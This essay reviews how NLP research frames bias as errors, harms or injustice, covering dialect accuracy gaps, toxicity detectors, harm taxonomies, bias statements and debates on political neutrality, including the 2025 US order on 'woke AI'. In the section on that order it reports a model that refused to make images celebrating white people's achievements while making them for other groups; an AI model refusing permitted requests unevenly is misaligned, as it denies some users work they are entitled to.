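| | Group 1 (900 items) | Group 2 (100 items) | All 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 88% | 91.6% |

Model A has higher average accuracy, and model B has higher worst-group accuracy. Replacing A with B causes 27 more errors for group 1 and 18 fewer for group 2, a net increase of nine. Someone who still prefers B must think that an error for group 2 matters at least one and a half times as much as an error for group 1. There may be good reasons to think so, but they depend on facts about people that neither accuracy score measures. For example, group 2 may have no other service to turn to, or an error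 rate of 30% may make the system useless to its members.

Part of the dispute is empirical. If a share w of the people who will use the system belong to group 2, then A is right 95 − 25w percent of the time and B is right 92 − 4w percent of the time, so B is more accurate on average when w is more than one seventh. A developer who expects group 2 to make up a fifth of the users, rather than the tenth in the test set, can choose B on average accuracy alone. But the conflict remains when the test set matches the users.

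Worst-group accuracy is also a rather extreme rule. Suppose a model C scores 89% on both groups. By that rule C is better than B, although it makes 27 more errors for group 1 and only one fewer for group 2. Few developers would make that trade. So some people who treat bias as a performance problem disagree with each other about whose errors count and by how much, and more measurement of the same errors won't resolve the disagreement.

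### Who chooses the ideal distribution

A critic can go further and argue that even the first formula involves a value judgment. Outcome disparity depends on an ideal distribution, which somebody has to choose. A program that writes about unnamed computer scientists could call them "he" as often as computer scientists are men, half the time, or never, and no test set can determine which is right.

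Shah and colleagues concede this and leave the criteria to the researcher. They also say that the current distribution may not be what most people consider ideal, and that people may find it hard to agree on an ideal one for moral reasons. In that case they suggest choosing only a direction, such as towards a more even split of pronouns. They also call bias an ethical issue, and their opening paragraph mentions "socially undesirable effects" alongside poor generalisation.

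A defender of the performance-based framing can fall back on error disparity. If a sentence makes clear that the doctor is a woman, the right German translation is *die Ärztin*, whatever anyone thinks about the number of women in medicine. Shah and colleagues fix the ideal for errors in advance as the same error for every group. Equality is a value too, but it is much less contentious than a quota of pronouns, at least until achieving it leaves some group worse off, as it does group 1 in the example above.

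This defence is sound where the answer key is sound, but label bias puts the key in question. To say that annotators have mislabelled a tweet in AAE as offensive, a researcher needs a view about what counts as offensive and whose judgement settles it. In other cases there is no key. Hovy and Prabhumoye discuss the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor, o bir hemşire". Its pronouns have no gender, but a translation program may turn it into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". They say the program should ideally report that it can't translate the sentence. That is sensible, but since either pronoun is grammatical, it is a judgement about what users are owed.

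The problem is most general in language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in existing text. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that a model with this goal learns to describe the existing world, whether or not anyone approves of it. By that standard, a model makes no mistake when it repeats a surplus of male doctors in the text.

The objection therefore limits the performance-based framing more than it refutes it. On many tasks, everyone agrees on the correct answers. Whether a program has transcribed a sentence correctly or solved an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on anyone's politics. If the program succeeds less often for some speakers, researchers can measure that gap without assuming any ideal beyond equal treatment.

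### Gaps in current language models

Problems of this kind provide some of the clearest recent evidence. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten from standard American English. The answers stay the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the wording. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested eight models on a modified version, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In both settings, all eight did worse overall on the AAE versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

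| Model, reasoning step by step | Standard English | AAE | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 gets 12.0% of answers wrong in one variety and 8.9% in the other, so a gap of about three points means about a third more wrong answers. Users can't count on better models to close the gap. The larger Qwen model is more accurate than the smaller one in both varieties, but its gap is almost three times as wide. In the Llama family, the larger model has the smaller gap.

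Yang also tried to trace the cause, which is a fair test of the claim that engineers can do so. The tokeniser, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, is not the main cause. It does cut text in AAE into slightly more pieces per word. For example, it may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three. But when Yang made nine models read both versions letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

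Yang also compared how different documents would adjust a model during training. The adjustments for the same problem written in standard English and in AAE were less similar than those for two unrelated documents in standard English. Reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers in later training, favoured one variety or the other depending on the task and the model. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. Engineers can therefore diagnose the bias, but less neatly than a list of four origins suggests, and they cannot fix it by replacing a single part.

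Dialect gaps also occur outside American English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares a prestigious and a less prestigious dialect of Arabic and finds higher accuracy on the prestigious one in all but one comparison, often by a small margin. It cites a 2025 study that found a similar drop, of 0.5% to 5%, for less prestigious varieties of English. The Arabic test items differed in only one grammatical feature at a time, so accuracy might be lower for a speaker who uses the whole dialect.

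The evidence on second-language speakers is harder to interpret. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of skill, then had each of 34 open-weight models answer 5,000 of the translations. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on several dimensions of fluency. A one-point increase on a dimension was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

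Another language model did the grading, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human readers (a correlation of 0.55). "Fluency" here also includes how well the writer develops the request's content. Anyone can expect a worse answer to a vaguer question, native speaker or not, so it seems wrong to call that part of the difference an error. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meaning, better spelling and vocabulary were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones.

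The ordinary engineering motive of improving performance may be a weak reason to close these gaps. If one in ten requests to GPT-5.5 were in AAE, and its accuracy on all requests were the same as on ReDial, closing the gap completely would raise its average accuracy by 0.3 points. A company might well find it easier to gain 0.3 points elsewhere. The motive is weakest for the smallest groups, and a developer who closes the gap anyway is probably doing so out of concern for the people affected.

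ReDial may also understate the problem, because its speakers were rewriting someone else's questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) criticises most tests of this kind for using synthetic or decontextualised language, and uses recorded conversations instead. It finds that how well a model recognises features of AAE poorly predicts whether it will use them in its replies. A score on one task may therefore reveal little about how a model handles the dialect in another.

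*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 real tweets, each paired with a machine translation into standard English. Six open-weight models labeled the sentiment of both versions. Depending on the model, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. If the two versions mean the same, at least one label in each of those pairs is wrong, though the comparison can't show which. Poor translation may explain some of the disagreement. For one model, Gemma 3, limiting the test to pairs whose translations the researchers had checked reduced the disagreement from 15% to 13%.

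The same researchers gave the models the first half of a tweet and asked which of two endings was better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The endings mean the same thing and each is correct in its own variety of English, so neither choice would count as an error in an accuracy score. Anyone who objects to the models' choice has to do so on other grounds.

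## The case for treating bias as harm

Blodgett and colleagues offer one ground for objecting to a model that disfavours "Imma stay in my room", which is that the treatment of a way of speaking affects the treatment of the people who speak that way. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Calling a system's behaviour "bias" already implies that the behaviour is bad.
2. If researchers don't state that judgement, nobody can check whether their measures and remedies fit it, and often they don't fit.
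3. Language helps to keep some social groups above others, so an output can harm people even if nobody loses a job or a loan.
4. Researchers should therefore say which behaviours are harmful, to whom, in what ways and why.

### From "bias" to harm

In the papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, the word "bias" implies a judgement, since they left out papers that use it in a purely technical sense. But the judgement need not be moral. An engineer who finds a bug also thinks that something is bad. Blodgett and colleagues describe the study of bias as a process "in which some system behaviors are deemed good and others harmful", which moves rather quickly from "bad" to "harmful". Saunders and Byrne could reply that a wrong translation is bad because it is wrong. The word alone doesn't show that bias is about harm, so the case for treating it as harm depends on the rest of the argument.

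The claim about measures is better supported. Researchers have used "racial bias" to describe the behaviour of word embeddings, sentiment programs and toxicity detectors. Someone who fears that employers will reject Black applicants needs a different test from someone who fears that platforms will silence Black users, and the phrase doesn't show which harm a researcher means.

Stating the harm doesn't guarantee a suitable measure, though. Most of the papers that gave allocational harm as a reason had no technique for it. But Blodgett and colleagues could see this mismatch because the papers had named the harm.

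### Why words can do harm

The argument depends mostly on its claim about language, which Blodgett and colleagues support with research from sociolinguistics, anthropology and social psychology. People use language to label groups, and these labels can imply that some groups rank above others. People also hold beliefs about language itself, which linguists call language ideologies. They may think that one variety is correct and educated and another is ignorant or rude. Such beliefs easily become beliefs about the speakers. In what is now the United States, Europeans justified violent colonisation partly by portraying the speech of non-white people as deficient.

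Blodgett and colleagues also point to how hard people fight over words. Campaigners have urged writers to stop calling immigrants "illegal", and some white speakers have insisted on keeping offensive place names that Indigenous people object to. These disputes show that people on both sides think words affect social standing, which is weaker evidence than showing the effect itself. Blodgett and colleagues report only the hope that gender-fair language will lead to more equal standing.

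The evidence on African American English (AAE) is better. Its speakers are disadvantaged by how they speak in schools, in the search for housing, and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. People cause these harms, so the argument must also show how software can contribute to them. One way is through training labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A program trained on such annotators' labels will learn some of their attitudes.

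Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", but they explain the harm by saying that language maintains social hierarchies. It is therefore unclear whether a demeaning sentence wrongs people as soon as a program produces it, as an insult does whether or not anyone believes it, or is harmful because many such sentences together change what people think and do. The second explanation requires evidence that the sentences have this effect. Later researchers have disagreed about which explanation is right.

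### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers ground their work in the literature on language and social hierarchy. They also want researchers to state explicitly why a behaviour is harmful, including the values behind that judgement, "no matter how obvious such values appear to be". Finally, they ask researchers to engage with the communities that a system affects and question the power that technologists have over those communities.

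Each recommendation comes with questions for researchers to investigate. One is whether "good" language just means language that existing systems handle easily. Researchers often describe social media posts as "noisy text" and try to "normalise" them, which can mean rewriting someone's dialect as a standard one. Under the harm-based framing, researchers have to justify this practice, though an engineer might see it as routine data preparation. Other questions are what extra burdens a system places on communities it works badly for, and whether those communities resist it.

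A researcher could accept the advice to define bias explicitly while rejecting the advice on power. Blodgett and colleagues object that the usual technical fixes assume the system should exist and leave decisions about it to its developers. That objection may be fair, but it concerns who should decide and doesn't follow from the need to define bias clearly.

### Six papers on African-American English

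Blodgett and colleagues apply their argument to the six papers on African American English. The four on taggers, parsers and language identifiers report only a gap in performance, while the two on toxicity detectors also explain why the gap matters. Blodgett was the first author of two of the four, so this is partly self-criticism.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested five classifiers, each trained on a different collection of tweets that people had labelled for abuse or hate speech. It compared how they labelled tweets by two groups of users, one whose language a statistical model associated with Black neighbourhoods and one whose language it associated with white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Across all five classifiers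 and their categories of abuse, the rate was significantly higher for Black-aligned tweets in nine of eleven comparisons. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues describe these as differences in performance, but Davidson and colleagues had no correct labels for the tweets they tested, so they could not count errors. They compared how often each classifier flagged tweets in the two sets, and took equal rates as the standard. The classifier with the 17.3% rate was good at reproducing the labels in its own collection. Its F1 score for offensive tweets, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. Someone who trusted those labels could say that the classifier had simply found more offensive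 tweets in one set than in the other.

Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. One common sexist insult, which people also use casually, appeared in 1.7% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, the difference usually shrank but didn't disappear.

They say that bias may make an abuse detector less accurate, but their main worry is that the detector will discriminate against the people it should protect. A platform may penalise members of a targeted group if it mistakes their speech for abuse, and it can't act against the people who abuse them if it misses the abuse.

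Blodgett and colleagues find three possible harms in the two papers. The harms affect different people, and a researcher would need different evidence for each.

| Possible harm | Who would suffer it | What a researcher would need to observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stigma | All speakers of AAE, including those who never post | Whether the scores lead people to think worse of AAE |
| Removal of posts | Writers of the posts, and readers who would have seen them | What platforms take down, and not only how a detector scores it |
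| Changing how one writes | Speakers who adapt to avoid trouble | How the same people write on the platform and elsewhere |

A difference in scores between two sets of tweets is some evidence for all three harms but does not establish any of them. For example, a speaker who has stopped using AAE on a platform will not be among the people whose posts are wrongly removed.

Researchers could take the same step for the other four papers. Davidson and colleagues mention that widely used language identifiers are more likely to classify AAE as non-English. A developer who collects English text with one of these programs will throw away some of what AAE speakers write, and a model trained on the rest will probably serve them less well. This explains who the error harms and how, and other researchers can test whether the harm happens that way.

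Blodgett and colleagues think even the two papers on toxicity don't go far enough, because none of the six draws on research about AAE and racism. Many people still regard AAE as bad English, and a program that scores it as offensive repeats an old insult to Black Americans. If the program made the same number of errors on legal prose, it would be just as inaccurate, but it would do lawyers much less harm.

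The history can also help explain why the gaps exist. Blodgett and colleagues quote a story, from a 2019 book by Ruha Benjamin, about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. His team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and when he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market". The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the gap began with a view about which customers mattered, and analyzing Siri's errors would not have revealed that.

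### Matching measures to harms

Researchers who treat bias as harm still need to know which harm a given test detects. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev and colleagues matched 43 existing measures to five kinds of harm, none of them allocational. The five are stereotyping, erasure, unequal quality of service, disparagement (treating a group as less valuable or less deserving of respect) and dehumanisation (denying a group's members human traits such as emotion or intelligence).

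The most useful example comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Researchers nearly always score this task by accuracy or a similar figure, so the harm that a test detects depends on its sentences. In a test called GAP, a program has to match "he" or "she" to the right name, and a difference in accuracy between the two pronouns is a quality-of-service harm. MAP uses the same sentences with neutral words in place of the gendered ones, so it also shows whether a program fails on pronouns that non-binary people use. Such a failure is a form of erasure. WinoBias pairs pronouns with occupations and detects whether a program associates doctors with men. A developer could improve a program's score on WinoBias without making it any better at ordinary sentences about women.

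Some measures combine several harms in one score. In an earlier test, Dev and other colleagues used sentences that pair nationalities with good and bad adjectives. "Canadians are nice" is a stereotype, while "Uzbekistanis are bad" is an insult that could be applied to any nationality. If the total score improves, a developer can't tell which harm has decreased.

Dev and colleagues admit that other readers might match the measures differently and that their scheme reflects an American perspective. They also list questions for anyone who publishes a measure, such as how its definition of bias relates to a harm and for which language and culture it makes sense. They warn that answering the questions doesn't make a measure valid and may give it "a false sense of validity".

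### Harm to the mind and harm in the act

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, criticise most definitions of representational harm for covering only observable behaviour. They would also include changes in what people believe, feel and pay attention to, when those changes may leave someone worse off. Suppose a program rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, but the bank approves the loan anyway. The applicant has lost nothing material, but may wrongly come to think less of themselves.

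Chien and Danks also discuss a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and received a list of men. They ask whether reading it might make a female player less inclined to pursue the sport or more stressed about succeeding at it, and whether other users might come to see soccer as a male game. They suggest measuring such effects with questionnaires that psychologists already use, such as a four-item scale of perceived competence. They present these harms as possibilities to investigate and don't claim that this user suffered any of them. Talat and Blodgett have since listed such "experiential" harms as a fourth kind, alongside allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms.

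Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish representational harms from the acts that cause them. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin introduced, is about what people do by saying things. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", one can distinguish the words, the act of making a request, and the result that the salt gets passed. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, like making a request. A representational harm is a result of such an act that reinforces a harmful social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or opportunity than others.

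| Act | Their definition, simplified | Their example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and unlike others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of real membership | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, without treating any trait as a mark of real membership | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
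| Erasing | Presents a social hierarchy as simpler, or its groups as more alike, than they are | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

They divide the three acts into 36 patterns, each with an example. Some examples sound friendly, such as praising a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity", which counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait.

The distinction between acts and results helps to sort out earlier lists of harms. In 2021 Blodgett listed people's reduced ability to take part in public discussion as a harm alongside stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues point out that reduced participation is a result, which nobody can measure from a system's outputs alone. Researchers would probably have to study how people behave over time. The same is true of the claim that toxicity detectors drive AAE speakers out of online discussion.

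Corvi and colleagues are less strict about the central result of their own theory. They hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, because it reproduces a view of the world that contains the hierarchy. The harm then follows from the definition, so no one needs to find evidence of it. On this view, a sentence does harm whether one user reads and dismisses it or thousands of people believe it. This will satisfy readers who think a demeaning statement is wrong in itself, but those who think of harm as a change for the worse in a person's life will want the kind of evidence that Chien and Danks propose to collect.

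The taxonomy also deals with one utterance at a time. A translation that makes a doctor male doesn't obviously fit any of the 36 patterns, since many doctors are men, and the problem may appear only across hundreds of translations. Corvi and colleagues think they could adapt their approach to such cases, but leave most of that to future work.

### The bias statement

The most direct attempt to put the recommendations into practice came from the Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP (GeBNLP). In 2020 its organisers asked every author to state, in a "bias statement", which behaviours the paper treats as bias, why they are harmful, in what ways and to whom. A reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences commented on each statement. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors welcomed this and that several said they had received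 useful suggestions. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the research improved.

Their example of a bad statement is that biased embeddings can lead to biased systems and contribute to social injustice. One of their good examples is that coreference systems that treat gender as fixed and binary are harmful because they "erase or exclude non-binary or transgender people". Another, about toxicity detectors, lists nearly the same three harms as the papers on AAE. As printed, it describes systems that rate mainstream American English as more toxic than AAE, which must be a slip, since all the harms it lists are to AAE speakers.

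They also reproduce a full statement for a paper on gender and occupations in embeddings. In it, the paper's authors identify a harm, the spread of stereotypes about what men and women can do, and the risk that systems will work less well for one gender. They call correlations between gender and occupation a symptom of "an inadequate training process". A reader could well object that the training worked as intended, but this objection is possible only because the assumption was written down.

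The workshop still required the bias statement in 2025. In their call for papers, *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (GeBNLP, 2025), the organisers write that each paper "should include" one and call this a requirement. It is less clear whether they still required it in 2026. *Call for Papers* (Basta, 2026), the first announcement of the meeting on 9 November, doesn't mention a bias statement. It only encourages authors to go beyond binary definitions of gender and to discuss how stereotypes about different groups intersect. The organisers may have dropped the requirement or stated it elsewhere, such as on the submission page.

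Even in 2025, the rule applied to only a small part of the field. *The 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (GeBNLP, 2025) reports that the workshop received 58 papers, up from 36 the year before, and accepted 35 for publication. Schulz and colleagues had found 207 apparently relevant papers in the ACL Anthology for 2022.

### Whether harms are too hard to measure

An engineer could accept the argument and still object that harms are much harder to measure than errors. A researcher can measure an error rate with a test set that includes the answers. Chien and Danks say that to learn whether a chatbot damages its users' confidence, researchers may need to question people before and after they use it and then follow them for years or even decades. Even then, researchers would find it difficult to attribute a change to one conversation. Frequent surveys would annoy users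 and bias the results, and users may not want to tell a company about their identity.

People who test systems for a living have similar trouble. Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* and found that they often couldn't use the publicly available tools, because some didn't measure what they needed and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using others. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman and colleagues, 2023), which covers programs that label images, compares five measurement approaches with four types of representational harm and finds no one-to-one match.

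Blodgett and colleagues reply that researchers who ignore how language and social hierarchy are related risk measuring "only what is convenient to measure". An invented example shows how badly this could go. Suppose a platform's detector wrongly flags 17% of harmless posts with features of AAE and 7% of other harmless posts. At first, speakers of AAE use those features in 80% of their posts, so the detector wrongly flags 15% of what they write:

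0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 7% = 15%

After a year of losing posts, they use those features in only 40%:

0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 7% = 11%

The gap between these speakers and everyone else has fallen from eight points to four, although the detector hasn't changed. It fell because people gave up their usual way of writing, which is one of the harms that the papers on toxicity warn about. The platform could still report that it has halved the bias. A test on a fixed set of tweets would not detect this harm either, since its results would stay the same.

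The reply doesn't make harms easier to measure, and it doesn't show that error rates usually mislead. If a platform automatically deletes every post its detector flags, counting the mistaken flags is a good way to measure one of the harms. Researchers who start from harm will often need indirect measures too. Chien and Danks expect to rely on some of the same behavioural measures they criticise, but as signs of what people think and feel. This is reasonable if someone checks that the signs are reliable, which is possible only after saying what they are supposed to indicate.

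A platform could cheaply estimate how many harmless posts it removes by having people review a sample. Finding out whether AAE speakers have changed how they write would be more expensive, because the platform would need to compare their posts with what they write elsewhere, and it has little commercial reason to do that.

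## Objections to making harm the central notion

Some critics would object to centering research on bias around harm even if researchers could measure every harm easily. Schulz and colleagues find the notion too narrow, because a system can contribute to an injustice without clearly making anyone worse off. Other critics think it depends too much on the researcher's values, because people disagree about which portrayals of a group are harmful.

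### Harm without discrimination, and the reverse

Schulz and colleagues define discrimination as treating groups or individuals differently in a way that is morally wrong, and argue that harm is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A coconut that falls on someone's head harms that person, but it is far from clear that anyone has wronged them. A court that punishes a thief harms the thief, but the punishment may be justified. On their account, a harm is a wrong only when the action that causes it is unjustified.

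Schulz and colleagues' example of discrimination without harm is the Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour removing toxic content from ChatGPT's output. They say that this is good pay locally, so it is hard to argue that the workers suffered economic harm. They still consider the arrangement unjust because it grew out of a colonial history that left opportunities and goods unfairly distributed. A company could offer the workers free therapy or a yoga retreat, which might ease any psychological damage but would not remove the injustice.

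This example has three weaknesses. The remark about local pay refers to Angola, not Kenya. Schulz and colleagues grant that the work may damage people psychologically, so it isn't clearly harmless. They also don't say whom the workers are treated differently from. The example does show that whether someone is harmed depends on what their situation is compared with. A worker paid $2 an hour may be better off than with no job but worse off than with a fair wage. Anyone who compares the worker's pay with a fair wage needs a view about what is fair before they can identify the harm.

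A hypothetical case shows the difference between harm and discrimination more clearly. Suppose an employer's program scores job applications, deducts ten points for features of African American English (AAE), and offers an interview to everyone who scores at least 70.

| Applicant | Features of AAE | Score before deduction | Final score | Interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 90 | 80 | Yes |
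| B | Yes | 75 | 65 | No |
| C | Yes | 50 | 40 | No |
| D | No | 65 | 65 | No |

D may need the job as badly as B does, so the rejection may hurt D just as much, but the program hasn't discriminated against D. A and C lose nothing through the deduction, since A still gets an interview and C wouldn't have got one without it. If they never learn about the deduction, it is hard to say how it has made their lives worse. Most people would probably still say the program discriminated against all three AAE speakers. If harm means a loss in someone's life, Schulz and colleagues are right on both points.

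NLP researchers can reply that they use "harm" more narrowly. An allocational harm, for instance, has to be unfair, which rules out D's rejection and the coconut. They might also call the deduction a representational harm to A and C, because it treats their way of speaking as inferior. This reply works only because the definitions already include unfairness. Someone still has to explain what is unfair, and fewer than half of the papers in Schulz and colleagues' sample tried to explain any of their ethical claims.

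### Injustice as the central notion

Schulz and colleagues also think that the terms "bias" and "harm" steer researchers towards technical fixes. These terms suggest that a system has prejudiced "beliefs" and wrongs its users, much as one person discriminates against another. Researchers then blame the training data, as they might blame a person's upbringing, and try to correct the data or the model. Schulz and colleagues would keep harm as one reason why discrimination is wrong, but would make injustice the central notion.

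They take their account of injustice from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. She describes a social structure as a network of positions and relations that people's practices create. Structural injustice occurs when those practices distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong". It becomes systemic when the unjust structure persists inside a complex system that reinforces itself, adapts, and shapes people's identities to fit it.

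The treatment of African American English fits this description fairly well. Prejudice against the dialect affects the labels that developers use to train detectors. If speakers then avoid the dialect online, the next system has fewer examples to learn from. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and repairing the detector changes only one part of the process.

In the invented hiring case, an engineer could remove the ten-point deduction, and B would get an interview. Someone looking for structural injustice would also ask why the employer grades the writing of people applying to drive a forklift, and which applicants had the chance to learn the style the program rewards.

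Researchers who start from harm can also ask who holds power over a technology and whether it should exist, as Blodgett and colleagues already do. The criticism therefore applies more to how most papers use the word "harm" than to the strongest version of the harm-based framing.

The evidence that vocabulary causes the focus on technical fixes is also weak. Schulz and colleagues noticed that papers about fairness justified their moral claims better than papers about harm, but dealt almost exclusively with mathematical definitions of fairness. The richer moral term evidently didn't draw researchers' attention to society. A simpler explanation is that engineers write about what they can build. Schulz and colleagues themselves mention the pressure to publish, win funding and satisfy employers.

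Haslanger's definition, as Schulz and colleagues quote it, uses the words "unjust" and "harmful", so we can't tell from it alone which arrangements are unjust. To decide that, they rely on a broad idea of democracy, in which all members of a society have equal rights and equal opportunities to take part. Many people would accept this standard, but it is much harder for an NLP researcher to measure than, say, the number of harmless posts that a platform deletes.

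### Fair systems and power

Facial recognition has often worked worse for women and people of colour, and one response has been to train it on more varied faces. Schulz and colleagues point out that better accuracy may give the authorities a more effective tool for controlling a minority. This is a good objection to making equal accuracy the goal, but less clearly an objection to making harm the central notion, since they themselves write that a more balanced dataset "might even increase harm". They also call facial recognition inherently unjust because it sorts people by facial features, including skin colour, but this is hard to believe of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

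Talat and Blodgett summarise a wider version of this criticism. They cite Kalluri (2020), who argues that asking whether a technology is biased distracts from how it distributes political power. They also cite Stark and Hutson (2021) on programs that supposedly recognise emotions. These programs rest on the assumption that a person's appearance reveals their inner life, and they can extend surveillance even if they seem to treat every group alike.

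Other critics ask whether people can refuse to take part at all. The *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019), for example, calls for respecting people's wish to be left out of data. This conflicts with an obvious remedy for unequal performance, which is to collect more text or speech from the people a system serves badly.

Suppose a prison uses speech recognition to search recorded phone calls, and the program makes more mistakes with Black callers. Closing the gap would spare some of them from suspicion over misheard words. It would also let the prison search more of what they and their families say. We can't tell from the error rates whether the prison should be searching the calls.

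A defender of the harm-based framing can count the loss of privacy as a harm, even if it affects every group equally. I think that is the right reply, but it requires changing the usual categories. NLP researchers mostly define allocational and quality-of-service harms by comparing groups, so they can easily overlook an intrusion that affects everyone alike. It is less certain that work on bias distracts people from questions of power, since Blodgett, at least, has written about both.

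### Disagreement about what is harmful

Making injustice the central notion would not satisfy critics who think that research on harm takes political sides. They point out that anyone who calls a portrayal harmful relies on a view about how people ought to portray the group. Others may reasonably reject that view. If a researcher turns it into a bias score, and a company trains a model to improve the score, the training will promote one side's values while being presented as a technical correction.

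People can disagree about whether a system's behavior is harmful, as with the gender bias workshop's model statement about coreference systems that treat gender as binary. Someone who believes that there are only two genders may see no harm in such a system and may think that the proposed remedy imposes a view they reject. An experiment can show whether a program correctly links "they" to Alex in "Alex said they were tired", but not whether a failure to do so demeans anyone.

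Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) don't share the critics' conclusion, but they give some of the best reasons for caution. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, they define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They think AI developers should try to approximate it because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, because it is difficult to know which viewpoint is best, and because institutions that serve the public often have practical reasons to stay neutral. All of these are also reasons for a developer not to build one contested account of harm into a model that people of every political view will use.

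Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that harmless and honest models must lean left, because developers give great weight to avoiding harm and to fairness, which he associates with progressive morality. Developers give no comparable instructions to honour loyalty, authority or tradition, which conservatives may also value. A conservative can therefore object to what developers leave out without favouring harm.

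Hagendorff accepts and defends this tilt. He thinks genuine neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm, and that efforts to remove the left-leaning bias legitimise "morally regressive positions". But he assumes that the disagreement about harm is already settled in favour of progressives. He supports this assumption partly by citing average personality differences between people on the left and right, and the records of left-wing and right-wing governments. Even if those findings are right, they don't show that any particular portrayal of a group is harmful.

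His evidence for the bias itself is also mixed. He admits that many studies of it have poor methods, especially those that give models political questionnaires, but he finds it convincing that so many studies agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if many of them share the same faults.

### The US executive order on "woke AI"

The United States government has adopted a standard for unbiased AI that relies on truth and neutrality instead of harm to social groups. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and its official text is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

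- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must "not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

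The order covers government purchases and disclaims any general aim of regulating AI models in the private market. It defines "language model" but not "truth", "neutrality" or "dogma". Its introduction describes DEI as including the suppression of facts about race or sex and discrimination on those grounds, which few people would defend. But the description also includes the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and the order names no comparable ideas from the political right.

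Part of the order's argument resembles the performance-based framing, since it objects that ideological biases can distort a model's "quality and accuracy". It gives three examples of what has gone wrong:

| Example in the order | What makes it objectionable |
| --- | --- |
| A model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images | The images were historically inaccurate |
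| A model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races | It treated groups unequally |
| A model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse | It ranked one moral concern above another |

Only the example of the historical figures is mainly about accuracy. The order criticizes the answer about a nuclear apocalypse for getting moral priorities wrong, which is a moral judgement, though one most people would agree with.

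The order was still in force in October 2026, though agencies have varied its wording when applying it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out how agencies should implement it. The memo repeats both principles but omits "such as DEI". It also describes the order's aim as outputs free from "harmful ideological biases", so even here the government explains what is wrong with bias partly by calling it harmful. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

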